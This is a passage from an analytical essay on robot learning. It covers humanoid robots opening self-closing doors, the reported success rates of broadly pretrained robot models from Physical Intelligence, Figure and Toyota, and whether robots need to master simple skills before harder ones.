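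Finally, the robot has to keep a self-closing door open while it passes through. Punching a swinging door doesn't give it enough momentum to stay open, and kicking it leaves the robot off balance as the door swings back, according to an engineer in IEEE Spectrum's *How to Make a Humanoid Robot Open a Door*. IHMC's earlier humanoid blocked the door with an arm so it could not latch again. *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals* (2024) reports that the robot's shoulders were 85% as wide as the doorway. It swayed into the frame and fell when it took its normal steps, so the engineers narrowed its steps.

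Alex took 45 seconds to get through a pull door. It spent 12 seconds approaching, 4 turning the handle to release the latch, 15 pulling the door open while staying clear of it, and 14 walking through. Turning the handle, which people think of as opening a door, took the least time.

### What doors share with other tasks

Most of these abilities are useful elsewhere:

| Ability | Other tasks that need it |
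|---|---|
| Find a handle and stop within reach | Opening drawers, picking up tools |
| Grip and turn | Using taps, keys and valves |
| Pull along an arc | Opening fridges, ovens and cupboards |
| Move the base and arm together | Pushing trolleys, making beds |
| Hold a self-closing door while passing through | Going through gates, but little else |

Opening a door has most in common with opening other hinged objects. CMU Robotics Institute's *A new system helps robots adapt to articulated objects* describes a single system, ArticuBot, that its developers tested on fridges, microwaves, dishwashers, drawers and cabinets. None of those requires the robot to pass through the opening.

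A self-closing pull door is a demanding test, but part of the difficulty is specific to doors. A robot that learns to brace the panel with one arm while squeezing past it will rarely need that skill in a kitchen. Learning to turn many kinds of handle would probably be more useful.

### From operators to learned policies

In June 2015 about two dozen robots competed in California in the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest run by the US defence research agency. One task was to open a door. Knight (2015), in *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*, reported that a doorknob had foiled some of the world's most advanced rescue robots. Even DRC-Hubo froze for minutes in front of the door during its winning run, according to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015).

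These robots also had human help. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes how one operator lined up a robot called Momaro with the door and another placed the robot's hand under the handle. Momaro then extended its legs, raising its whole body and pushing the handle up. It opened the door in both of its runs. The first took 2 minutes 25 seconds, including the drive from the previous task, because the robot had stopped too far away and missed the handle. The second took 27 seconds.

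Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, describe another near miss. During the rehearsal, their humanoid caught its protective head cage on the door frame as it stepped sideways through. Its controller detected the unexpected force and kept both feet on the ground. The researchers were startled that no team in the finals had its robot hold on to the door frame for support. They also report that behaviours that had worked perfectly in the laboratory became erratic on supposedly identical equipment at DARPA test sites. The teams knew what kind of handle to expect, so most had not prepared for much variation, and their robots could be reliable in their own laboratories without being robust to changes in conditions.

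In 2022 Hiroshi Ito of Hitachi and three colleagues replaced most of the hand-programming with learning. They split the task into approaching the door, opening it and passing through, and trained a separate network, or module, for each part on recordings of a person steering the robot. Hitachi explains that each module predicts what the camera will see next, and the robot follows the module whose predictions best match the real image. This lets the robot respond to some interruptions without being programmed for them. If someone moves it back to its starting point while it is opening the door, the approach module takes over again, and if someone opens the door for it, it skips straight to passing through.

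Roy reports in *Efficient Multitask Learning Possible with a Predictive Model* that the robot grasped the handle and pushed the door open in 96.8% of 250 attempts. They covered 25 starting positions, 2.5 centimetres apart, including some that nobody had demonstrated. But the figure covers only the opening step, and the robot tended to fail when the handle's colour clashed with the one in training. The New Scientist article *Robot learns to open doors by splitting the task* warned that splitting a task into modules speeds up training but may make the robot less adaptable.

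This success supports dividing a task into simple parts. It doesn't support teaching simple skills first, because each of the three parts had its own network and the developers could have trained them in any order.

### Practising on unfamiliar doors

The robot in *Adaptive Mobile Manipulation for Articulated Objects In the Open World* (2024) kept learning on doors it had not been trained on. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from an arm and a wheeled base for about $25,000. They gave it ten demonstrations on each of 12 objects, including doors, drawers and cabinets, then tested it on eight unfamiliar objects in four campus buildings.

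To keep the learning manageable, the researchers fixed the general sequence. The robot always grasped the handle first, then chose from three kinds of movement: unlocking, rotating and opening. It had to learn which movements to use, exactly where to grip, and how far and in which direction to move.

After training on demonstrations alone, the robot succeeded about half the time. It then practised on each new object for five rounds of five attempts, which took less than an hour. A person scored each attempt, and the robot continued to train on the original demonstrations to keep its behaviour from drifting too far from them. Average success rose to 95%. The largest gain was on lever handles, from 10% to 90%. On one of the two lever doors, the robot had never succeeded before it practised.

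The demonstrations therefore carried over only partly to new objects, and practice on each new object made up most of the difference. The researchers did not report whether practising on one unfamiliar door made the next one quicker to learn, which would have been a useful test of transfer. They also measured only whether the robot opened the door, not whether it could go through.

The same researchers found that some robots fail at doors because of their hardware, which training cannot fix. An expert steered a popular commercial robot, the Stretch RE1, through five attempts on a lever door and five on a door with a knob. All ten failed because the arm was too weak. Requiring robots to master doors first would exclude such a robot from every other job, including light ones it might do well.

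### Humanoids at the door

In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid policy called DoorMan entirely in simulation, using ordinary colour images instead of depth sensors. They first trained a policy by trial and error, giving it exact information about the door's position. A second policy learned to imitate the first from camera images, then practised on its own.

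The first policy got stuck at the handle. Clumsy attempts to grasp it led to collisions and penalties, so the policy learned to avoid grasping. The researchers solved this by saving a snapshot of the simulation whenever the robot reached a new stage and starting some later attempts from those snapshots. With 100 snapshots per stage, the policy reached every stage after about 1,700 rounds of training. With ten it needed more than 4,000, and with none it failed. The method resembles a reverse curriculum, but training switched between early and late stages at random, and the robot did not have to master one stage before moving to another.

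DoorMan succeeded 83% of the time on real doors it had never seen. People steering the same robot with the same walking controller succeeded 80% of the time if they had more than three months' full-time experience of steering robots, and 60% if they were beginners. To succeed, the robot had to start a metre in front of the door and finish a metre beyond it, a much stricter requirement than just opening the door. Xue and colleagues do not give the number of real-world attempts, so the three-point lead over experts may be due to chance.

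The policy succeeded much more often when colours, textures and lighting varied during training. In simulated tests on unfamiliar doors, it succeeded in 81% to 86% of attempts, depending on the type of door. A version trained without this variation succeeded in only 5% to 20%.

IHMC's engineers instead programmed Alex's door behaviour by hand. The robot opened a push door in all 11 attempts and a pull door in all 12. In another run, a person pulled the door out of its hand four times and then blocked the doorway. Alex tried again each time, waited for the person to move, and finished in 65 seconds. But the engineers did not repeat the walk through the doorway in the reliability test, because Alex was not good enough at walking, an even more basic skill than opening a door, and a fall could have damaged it.

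### Holson's three doors

Holson set up his Humanoid Olympic Games after the World Humanoid Robot Games disappointed him. He thought people cared more about robots doing chores than about robots kickboxing. His 15 challenges fall into five events: doors, laundry, basic tools, fingertip work and wet jobs. The medal for each challenge goes to the first general-purpose robot to do the task by itself within ten times Holson's own time.

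The door event becomes harder in two ways:

- **Bronze:** go through a push door with a round knob.
- **Silver:** go through a self-closing push door with a lever handle.
- **Gold:** go through a self-closing pull door with a lever handle.

Holson calls the last of these the "bossfight of doors", because the robot must either block the door with a second limb or get through before it closes. He once programmed a robot to do it, but the robot took more than four minutes and needed a special doorstop.

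He expected someone to win bronze by December 2025. IHMC won it in October with an 18-second run. On 22 December, Physical Intelligence published a video of its robot going through a self-closing door with a lever handle, which was the gold-medal task. The company did not report trying the two lower-level doors first. The levels are not strictly ordered by difficulty, since a round knob may be harder than a lever for some grippers.

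### One success or a success rate

Both medals are based on filmed successes, which show that a robot can do the task but not how often it succeeds. A robot that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Physical Intelligence's 52% average covers all its challenge tasks, and the company gives no separate figure for the door.

Even a perfect score on a short test can leave a lot of doubt about the true success rate. For each result, the table gives the lowest true success rate at which a result at least as good would happen one time in 20. For n successes in n attempts, that is the value of p for which p<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. The table includes two further results from IHMC's paper: a test of a Unitree humanoid, and a 2024 experiment in which ANYmal, a four-legged robot, relied on external cameras to track its position and the door.

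| Test | Result | Lowest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any task, one attempt | 1 of 1 | 5% |
| Alex, opening a pull door | 12 of 12 | 78% |
| ANYmal, going through a pull door | 20 of 20 | 86% |
| Unitree humanoid, opening a pull door | 32 of 32 | 91% |
| Hitachi's robot, opening a push door | 242 of 250 | 94% |

These figures apply only to the conditions of each test. Alex was tested on only one laboratory door, on one night, so its 12 successes are weak evidence of how it would do in a different building.

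The criterion for success also differs between tests. *DoorBot* (2025) counts a door as open once it has turned more than 45 degrees. At that angle, a door 90 centimetres wide leaves only about 26 centimetres of clear width for a robot walking straight ahead, so the robot would still have to push the door further to get through.

### Does learning doors help with other tasks?

None of these projects measured whether training on doors helps a robot learn a different kind of task. *Robust and Adaptive Door Operation with a Mobile Robot* expresses the hope that reliable door opening will lead to general skill with hinged and sliding objects, but does not test this. *LocoManiLab* (2026) could have measured it, because it evaluated three policies on opening a fridge, carrying a cup and handling boxes on a conveyor. But it trained each policy separately for each task, so no skill could carry over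 from one task to another. On the real robot, opening the fridge produced the largest gap between the best policy and the others. That is a good reason to include hinged doors in a test, but it is not a reason to train on them first.

IHMC's records of working time come closest to measuring reuse. Its engineers spent about 11 hours programming Alex to open its first door, a pull door. They later programmed it to open a push door from scratch in two hours. Adapting the pull-door program to a similar door in the break room took almost as long, 1 hour 54 minutes, even though the software could mirror the movements automatically. The new door had a stronger handle spring, and Alex kept falling on the way through. Combining a door program with one for picking up a bottle took about an hour and a quarter. These figures measure how quickly engineers can reuse their own work, so they do not show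 that a robot that has learned to open doors will learn other things faster.

The evidence for teaching walking first is stronger. DoorMan began with a controller that could already walk, so it didn't have to learn balance and door handles at the same time. *Sumo* (2026) used a ready-made walking policy for several tasks in simulation. Its humanoid opened a door and pushed a chair in all ten attempts at each, and pushed a table in eight of ten. Both projects built harder skills on a basic one, though neither trained a comparison robot without the walking policy.

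To test the same claim for doors, researchers could give three identical robots the same total amount of training and then test them on loading a dishwasher. One would practise on doors before starting on dishwashers, one would practise on both throughout, and one would practise only on dishwashers. Comparing the first and third robots would show whether door practice is worth the time it takes from dishwasher practice, and comparing the first and second would show whether it needs to come first. To test the mastery claim, the researchers could also vary how reliably the first robot had to open doors before it moved on. Door practice could plausibly help with a dishwasher because both tasks involve a handle and a hinge, whereas folding laundry would be a much harder test of transfer.

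## Broadly trained robots in homes and workplaces

Physical Intelligence got its robot through Holson's hardest door by fine-tuning a model already trained on many tasks. This approach is the main alternative to training in stages. Easy and hard tasks go into the same pretraining, and the model doesn't have to succeed at one task before training on the next.

Physical Intelligence argues that telling a robot to begin a sandwich by picking up the knife is useless if the robot doesn't know how to pick up a knife, and advocates of basic skills would agree. The company wants to train its model on behaviour so varied that a new task will usually resemble something the model has already done, rather than teach it picking up, then holding, then spreading. It therefore accepts the claim that basic skills are necessary but does not rely on the other two claims.

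### What pretraining added

The fine-tuned model had a 52% success rate on Holson's challenges and averaged 72% progress. If a success counts as 100% progress, the failed attempts averaged about 42%. Physical Intelligence says the policies are often inconsistent and that it did not do everything it could to make them reliable.

The robot completed gold-medal tasks in three of the five events and silver-medal tasks in the other two. Practice at basic skills would not have won gold in those two, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which was against the rules.

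The comparison model without robot pretraining never succeeded, but its failure does not show which part of the pretraining mattered, because the model had none of it. It may have needed a few basic skills such as gripping, practice on a wide variety of tasks, or just some familiarity with robot arms and cameras.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports a more careful test by a team at the Toyota Research Institute. The team pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, which included more than 500 of the team's own tasks. It then fine-tuned the model on single tasks and compared the results with policies trained only on that one task. The real-world trials were blind and randomised, with 50 attempts per task for each policy under each set of conditions.

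Overall, the pretrained policies succeeded more often and needed less data to learn new tasks. They were also more robust. The fine-tuned policies were clearly better than the single-task ones on three of 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining under ordinary conditions, and on ten when the team changed the conditions. Experience of other tasks therefore made a policy more robust at its own task, and the case for simple skills depends on this kind of transfer. But the other tasks were a broad mixture, so the result doesn't show that the simple ones were responsible.

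Pretraining did not help everywhere. The fine-tuned policy turned a cup upside down in only 33.5% of attempts, because the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200. Without fine-tuning, the broad model did no better overall than the single-task policies, and it did worse in ordinary real-world conditions. The team later found an error in how it had prepared the pretraining data, which may have contributed.

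### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, published the largest home trial of this approach so far. Its model, Helix 2.5, first trained on a collection called Index, which consists of videos of people's everyday actions filmed with phones and wearable cameras. Figure then fine-tuned it on three chores and tested it in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules:

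| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | One minute per toy |
| Fold towels | Each towel's four corners within about an inch of one another | Three minutes per towel |
| Make the bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, duvet smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

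The robot got no credit for finishing part of a chore, and a run failed if a person had to step in for safety. Figure set the grading rules in advance and, for each chore, used the same fixed version of the model in every home. The toys, towels and bedding were also new to the robot, but Figure had collected fine-tuning data for all three chores in other places.

The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Levi in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, published in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A second version with the same design and fine-tuning data, but no pretraining on Index, succeeded in 8.3% of attempts according to Levi and 9% according to others. Figure changed nothing else, so the pretraining almost certainly caused the gap.

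The gap between a 56% success rate with pretraining and 9% without it can come from a smaller gap at each step of a chore. If those rates applied to clearing 14 toys from a living room, with an equal and independent chance of failure at each toy, pretraining would have cut the failure rate per toy from about 16% to 4%. That is a large improvement, but not enough for a household. If the three chores were equally reliable and independent, the pretrained robot would complete all three about 18% of the time.

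Some of the gain probably came from the robot's ability to recover from mistakes. Infobae reports that it would step back to reposition itself, change its stance, or walk around the bed to straighten a bad fold. The BEHAVIOR Challenge robots could not recover this way when they closed their grippers on empty air.

The result also suggests that a robot can get much of its physical experience second-hand, as LeCun's argument about children implies. It counts against Brooks's expectation that videos of people would leave out too much. However, the robot could handle toys, towels and duvets without a precise grip, and it did not try to light a match, which requires more precision.

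It is less clear how far the learning had to transfer. The model may have watched people fold a very large number of towels, even though none of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of Index. Levi reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of one day's growth would be more than 950 hours. Infobae treats the 1.9% figure as ruling out the possibility that the model had seen many examples of the chores. If it had seen many, the trial shows transfer from people to robots and from one home to another, but not necessarily from simple chores to complex ones.

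In a separate experiment, Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. The models' errors in predicting the robot's next action fell so steadily with more data that Figure could forecast the error of the model trained on the most data from the errors of the other three. However, prediction error doesn't directly measure how often a robot succeeds at a task.

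### Hard chores in familiar kitchens

Physical Intelligence and Figure both compared robots with broad experience to robots without it. Neither company trained a second model on the same data in a different order, or held a model back until it passed a test. Their results therefore strongly support a mild form of the necessity claim, but provide no evidence about whether order or mastery matters.

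The timing of the companies' work is harder to reconcile with the mastery claim. In January 2026, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* showed a humanoid working with a dishwasher, which the company believed was the most complex task a humanoid had ever completed autonomously. Eight months later, the next version of the system still failed 44% of the time at putting away toys, folding towels and making beds.

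The setting seems to explain this. According to Infobae, Helix 02 depended on data from the places where it would later work, while Helix 2.5 had never seen the homes in its trial. A complex chore in a familiar kitchen can be easier for a robot than a simple chore in an unfamiliar bedroom. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) had already described doing even a simple task in a new setting as the biggest challenge in robotics. A curriculum that only ranks tasks, such as doors before dishes, doesn't account for differences between kitchens, which may matter more.

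Figure did separate out one basic skill in Helix 02, which relies on a controller for balance and whole-body movement. The controller learned from more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion and from trial and error in simulation, and it replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code. Like the ready-made walking controller beneath DoorMan, it lets the rest of the system learn chores without also learning to stay upright. This is a good practical reason to build balance first on a robot with legs, but not to teach it doors or drawers first.

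### Making a skill reliable afterwards

Broad training followed by fine-tuning often produces a robot that succeeds about half the time. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence raised that rate with reinforcement learning on real robots. After pretraining a model and fine-tuning it on demonstrations of a task, they repeat this cycle:

1. The robot attempts the whole task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
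2. A second network learns to predict, from the camera images, how many more moments the robot needs to finish.
3. The program uses those predictions to mark each action as better or worse than expected.
4. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, along with their marks. When the robot works, the program asks it for the good kind.

Suppose the second network predicts that a robot folding a shirt is 400 moments from finishing. After 50 moments, the prediction has fallen to 300. The robot has made 100 moments of progress in 50, so the program marks those actions as good. If the robot instead drops a sleeve and the prediction rises to 450, the program marks the actions as bad. This gives the robot feedback throughout the task, even though people judge only the final result.

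Amin and colleagues tested the method on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. To make espresso, two robot arms had to grind the beans, press down the grounds, lock the filter holder into a commercial machine, fetch a cup, extract a double shot and serve it, all within 200 seconds. Practice on the robot roughly halved the failure rate for espresso and for a varied laundry task, and more than doubled the number of successes per hour. The success rate exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In a longer run, the robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

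The method can also fix a specific mistake. One policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time, with no new demonstrations or corrections.

The espresso result is the closest thing so far to a counterexample to the strict mastery claim. The model learned to make espresso reliably from a base of broad experience, without first being required to become reliable at simple tasks. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that the arms stayed in place at a single machine, which is much easier than working around a house. But making espresso is still a long and delicate task.

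The method works without a curriculum because, as the exploration argument implies, a pretrained robot already succeeds often enough to learn from its attempts. Amin and colleagues likewise say their simple approach to exploration is adequate because the starting policy is already reasonable.

To limit drift, they also take the unusual step of going back to the original pretrained model in each cycle and training it on all the data collected so far for the task, instead of continuing from the latest version. This requires some repetition. The process also takes a lot of human labour, because people have to label results, correct mistakes and reset the scene, and each round of box assembly used 960 attempts.

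### One model in place of several specialists

The π∗0.6 method produces a separate specialist for each task. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (April 2026) tried to combine those abilities in one general model. They trained it on good and poor demonstrations, failures, and recordings of the specialists at work. A model that imitates such a mixture ordinarily learns to behave like an average of it. To prevent this, they labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, then asked the trained model for fast, high-quality work without mistakes.

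The general model matched the specialist models at laundry, espresso and boxes without further training on those tasks, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. It also folded T-shirts in 80% of attempts on an industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data. So the reliability a robot gains from specialised practice after broad training can feed back into the next general model.

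In one test of how well the model combines skills it already has, the robot had to put a sweet potato into an air fryer. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that it succeeded 5% of the time on its own and 95% of the time with human guidance. The person gave instructions in words and did not steer the arm, so the robot could evidently already make the movements but lacked a plan for using them. This is encouraging for Gajewski's view that existing AI can chain together reliable dexterous acts, since a language model could perhaps give the instructions instead of a person.

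It is debatable how new the task was. Physical Intelligence found only two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in its own data. But The Decoder points out that an outside dataset used in training shows a different robot opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the sweet potato task. The company considers those recordings quite different, but concedes that with so much data it can hardly be certain which tasks are new.

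### Robots at work

The best-known factory trial of a humanoid took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Assembly Magazine (2025), two robots worked on one task, picking up sheet-metal parts and placing them on a fixture, where conventional robots welded them. In *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the company Figure reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts placed. The robots had to place each part to within five millimetres in about two seconds.

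Figure set three targets: a cycle of 84 seconds, all three parts correctly placed in more than 99% of cycles, and no shift in which a person had to pause or reset the robot. It doesn't report how often the robots met them. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours works out to a rough average of 150 seconds per cycle. That is much longer than 84 seconds, but the running time may include waiting for the production line, so the robots weren't necessarily slow.

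The accuracy target is also less demanding than it sounds. A robot working in 84-second cycles can complete about 430 in a ten-hour shift. At exactly 99% accuracy, it would still misplace a part about four times per shift, and someone or something would have to correct each mistake.

The forearm, where Figure had packed motors, electronics and moving cables into a small space, failed more often than any other part of the robot. This was a hardware problem that no order of training would have fixed, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next robot.

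Physical Intelligence's partners use robots for more varied work. In *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026), Weave describes robots that fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra describes robots that pack online orders in warehouses. Ultra reports one full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Staff at both companies watch remotely and step in when a robot gets stuck.

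The remote staff make an imperfect robot usable. They provide the ability to notice and correct a failure, which the robot lacks and the earlier formula for retries depends on. A robot that fumbles one order in 30 can still send out nearly every order correctly if someone catches the mistake. The corrections also become training data for the next model.

The same arrangement is coming to private homes. The company 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid called NEO. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and that owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated chores. Owners who do so let a stranger see inside their house. Remote supervision also lets 1X sell the robot before it has mastered even ordinary chores.

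By October 2026, companies were using Physical Intelligence's models for jobs as different as packing goods and driving a wheel loader. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes a team that got its robot to smooth the edges of small metal parts after four days of work with the model. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company still had no revenue, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Ultra describes its own robots as earning money, so Physical Intelligence's lack of revenue may reflect its business strategy more than how well its models work.

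### Why companies start with narrow jobs

Most broadly trained robots in homes and workplaces do one repetitive job. One possible reason is that companies expect a robot to learn skills in its first job that it will need for its second. Another is that mistakes in the first job have minor consequences.

Weave explains its choice to start with laundry mostly by pointing to demand. Every household has laundry, it takes a lot of time, and larger families have more of it. Weave also calls folding one of the hardest problems in handling objects, so it did not choose the job for being simple. But a badly folded shirt does little harm, because someone can refold it. Packing mistakes are also easy to fix if a person catches them before the parcel leaves.

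BMW had different reasons, saying that humanoids suit physically demanding, unsafe or repetitive work. It also put up extra barriers and partitions around the robots, which reduced the harm a mistake could do. After the pilot, BMW planned to use Figure's next robot to put parts in order for the assembly line, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*. Picking up metal parts might well help with that job, but neither BMW nor Figure has published a comparison with a robot that skipped that earlier task.

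The wheel loader fits this pattern less well. It operates with nobody inside, scooping up material and tipping it into a truck at a commercial site in Utah. A mistake with heavy machinery could be very expensive, but companies may accept that risk where the work is repetitive enough to be worth automating.

There is some evidence that data collected on the job improves the underlying model. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to its pretraining, Weave's robots had 42% fewer runs of missed grasps and needed half as many interventions per load. Adding Ultra's data increased the number of items Ultra's robots packed per hour. Both gains were on the job the data came from, and Physical Intelligence has not reported whether data from folding clothes made a robot better at packing boxes.

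Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* comes a little closer to showing that simple skills help a robot learn harder ones. The model that had folded towels and sorted packages learned to load a dishwasher with no new algorithms, "just new data". This shows that one design can learn all three jobs. To show that folding towels helped, Figure would also need to report how much dishwasher data a model without the earlier training needs.

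Waymo's driverless taxis are a useful comparison because the service expanded in clear steps. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in suburban Phoenix in 2020, later added the denser streets of San Francisco and Los Angeles, and began taking the public onto freeways only in late 2025. Both difficulty and risk could explain the move from quiet suburbs to busy cities, but only risk explains the late move to freeways well. Freeways have no junctions with traffic lights and hardly any pedestrians, so they are in many ways simpler to drive on than the streets of central San Francisco, but a mistake at 65 miles an hour is much more likely to kill someone.

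Waymo's steps limited where its cars could carry passengers, but a company can train its software on every kind of road while offering rides on only a few. Similarly, a company can train robots on many tasks while putting them to work on only a few. The consequences of mistakes seem to explain better than any theory of learning why companies give robots some jobs before others, and the order of those jobs is poor evidence about how robots should be trained.

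### What the companies leave out

Even on a generous reading of these records, the robots' reliability is hard to judge. If Ultra's 96.4% is the share of working time the robot ran autonomously, which is how Weave measures autonomy, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. That could mean 35 interruptions of half a minute each, which would require someone to watch the robot almost constantly, or three or four of five minutes each, which would let one person supervise many robots. The figure also covers only one shift, and Ultra does not give figures for its other shifts.

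A log of every attempt, every intervention and what went wrong would be more useful than a percentage, because outsiders could see whether the robot failed at basic actions such as grasping or at the harder parts of the job. Physical Intelligence's partners must have some record like this, because they use failures to decide what data to collect next. That process is a sort of curriculum, ordered by the robot's mistakes rather than by anyone's idea of what is simple.

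Averages can also obscure differences between tasks. Physical Intelligence's 52% and Figure's 56% could each combine a task that nearly always worked with one that hardly ever did. The robot could then be quite useful for the first task, and the average would understate its usefulness there.

The two companies' results also differ in who chose the tasks. Figure chose its own three chores, so its result doesn't show how the robot would have done at the dozens it did not choose. Physical Intelligence attempted a list written by Holson, which makes its lower score in some ways more informative. Exame also notes that the field has no widely accepted standard tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to check a company's results or compare them with a rival's.

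The Toyota team shows that better reporting is possible. It published the number of attempts, the uncertainty in each success rate, the tasks on which its method lost, and the mistake it found in its own data. It warns against reading too much into any absolute success rate, because researchers can raise or lower one by changing how widely the objects' starting positions vary. The team aimed for tasks on which its policies would succeed about half the time, since those show the differences between policies most clearly.
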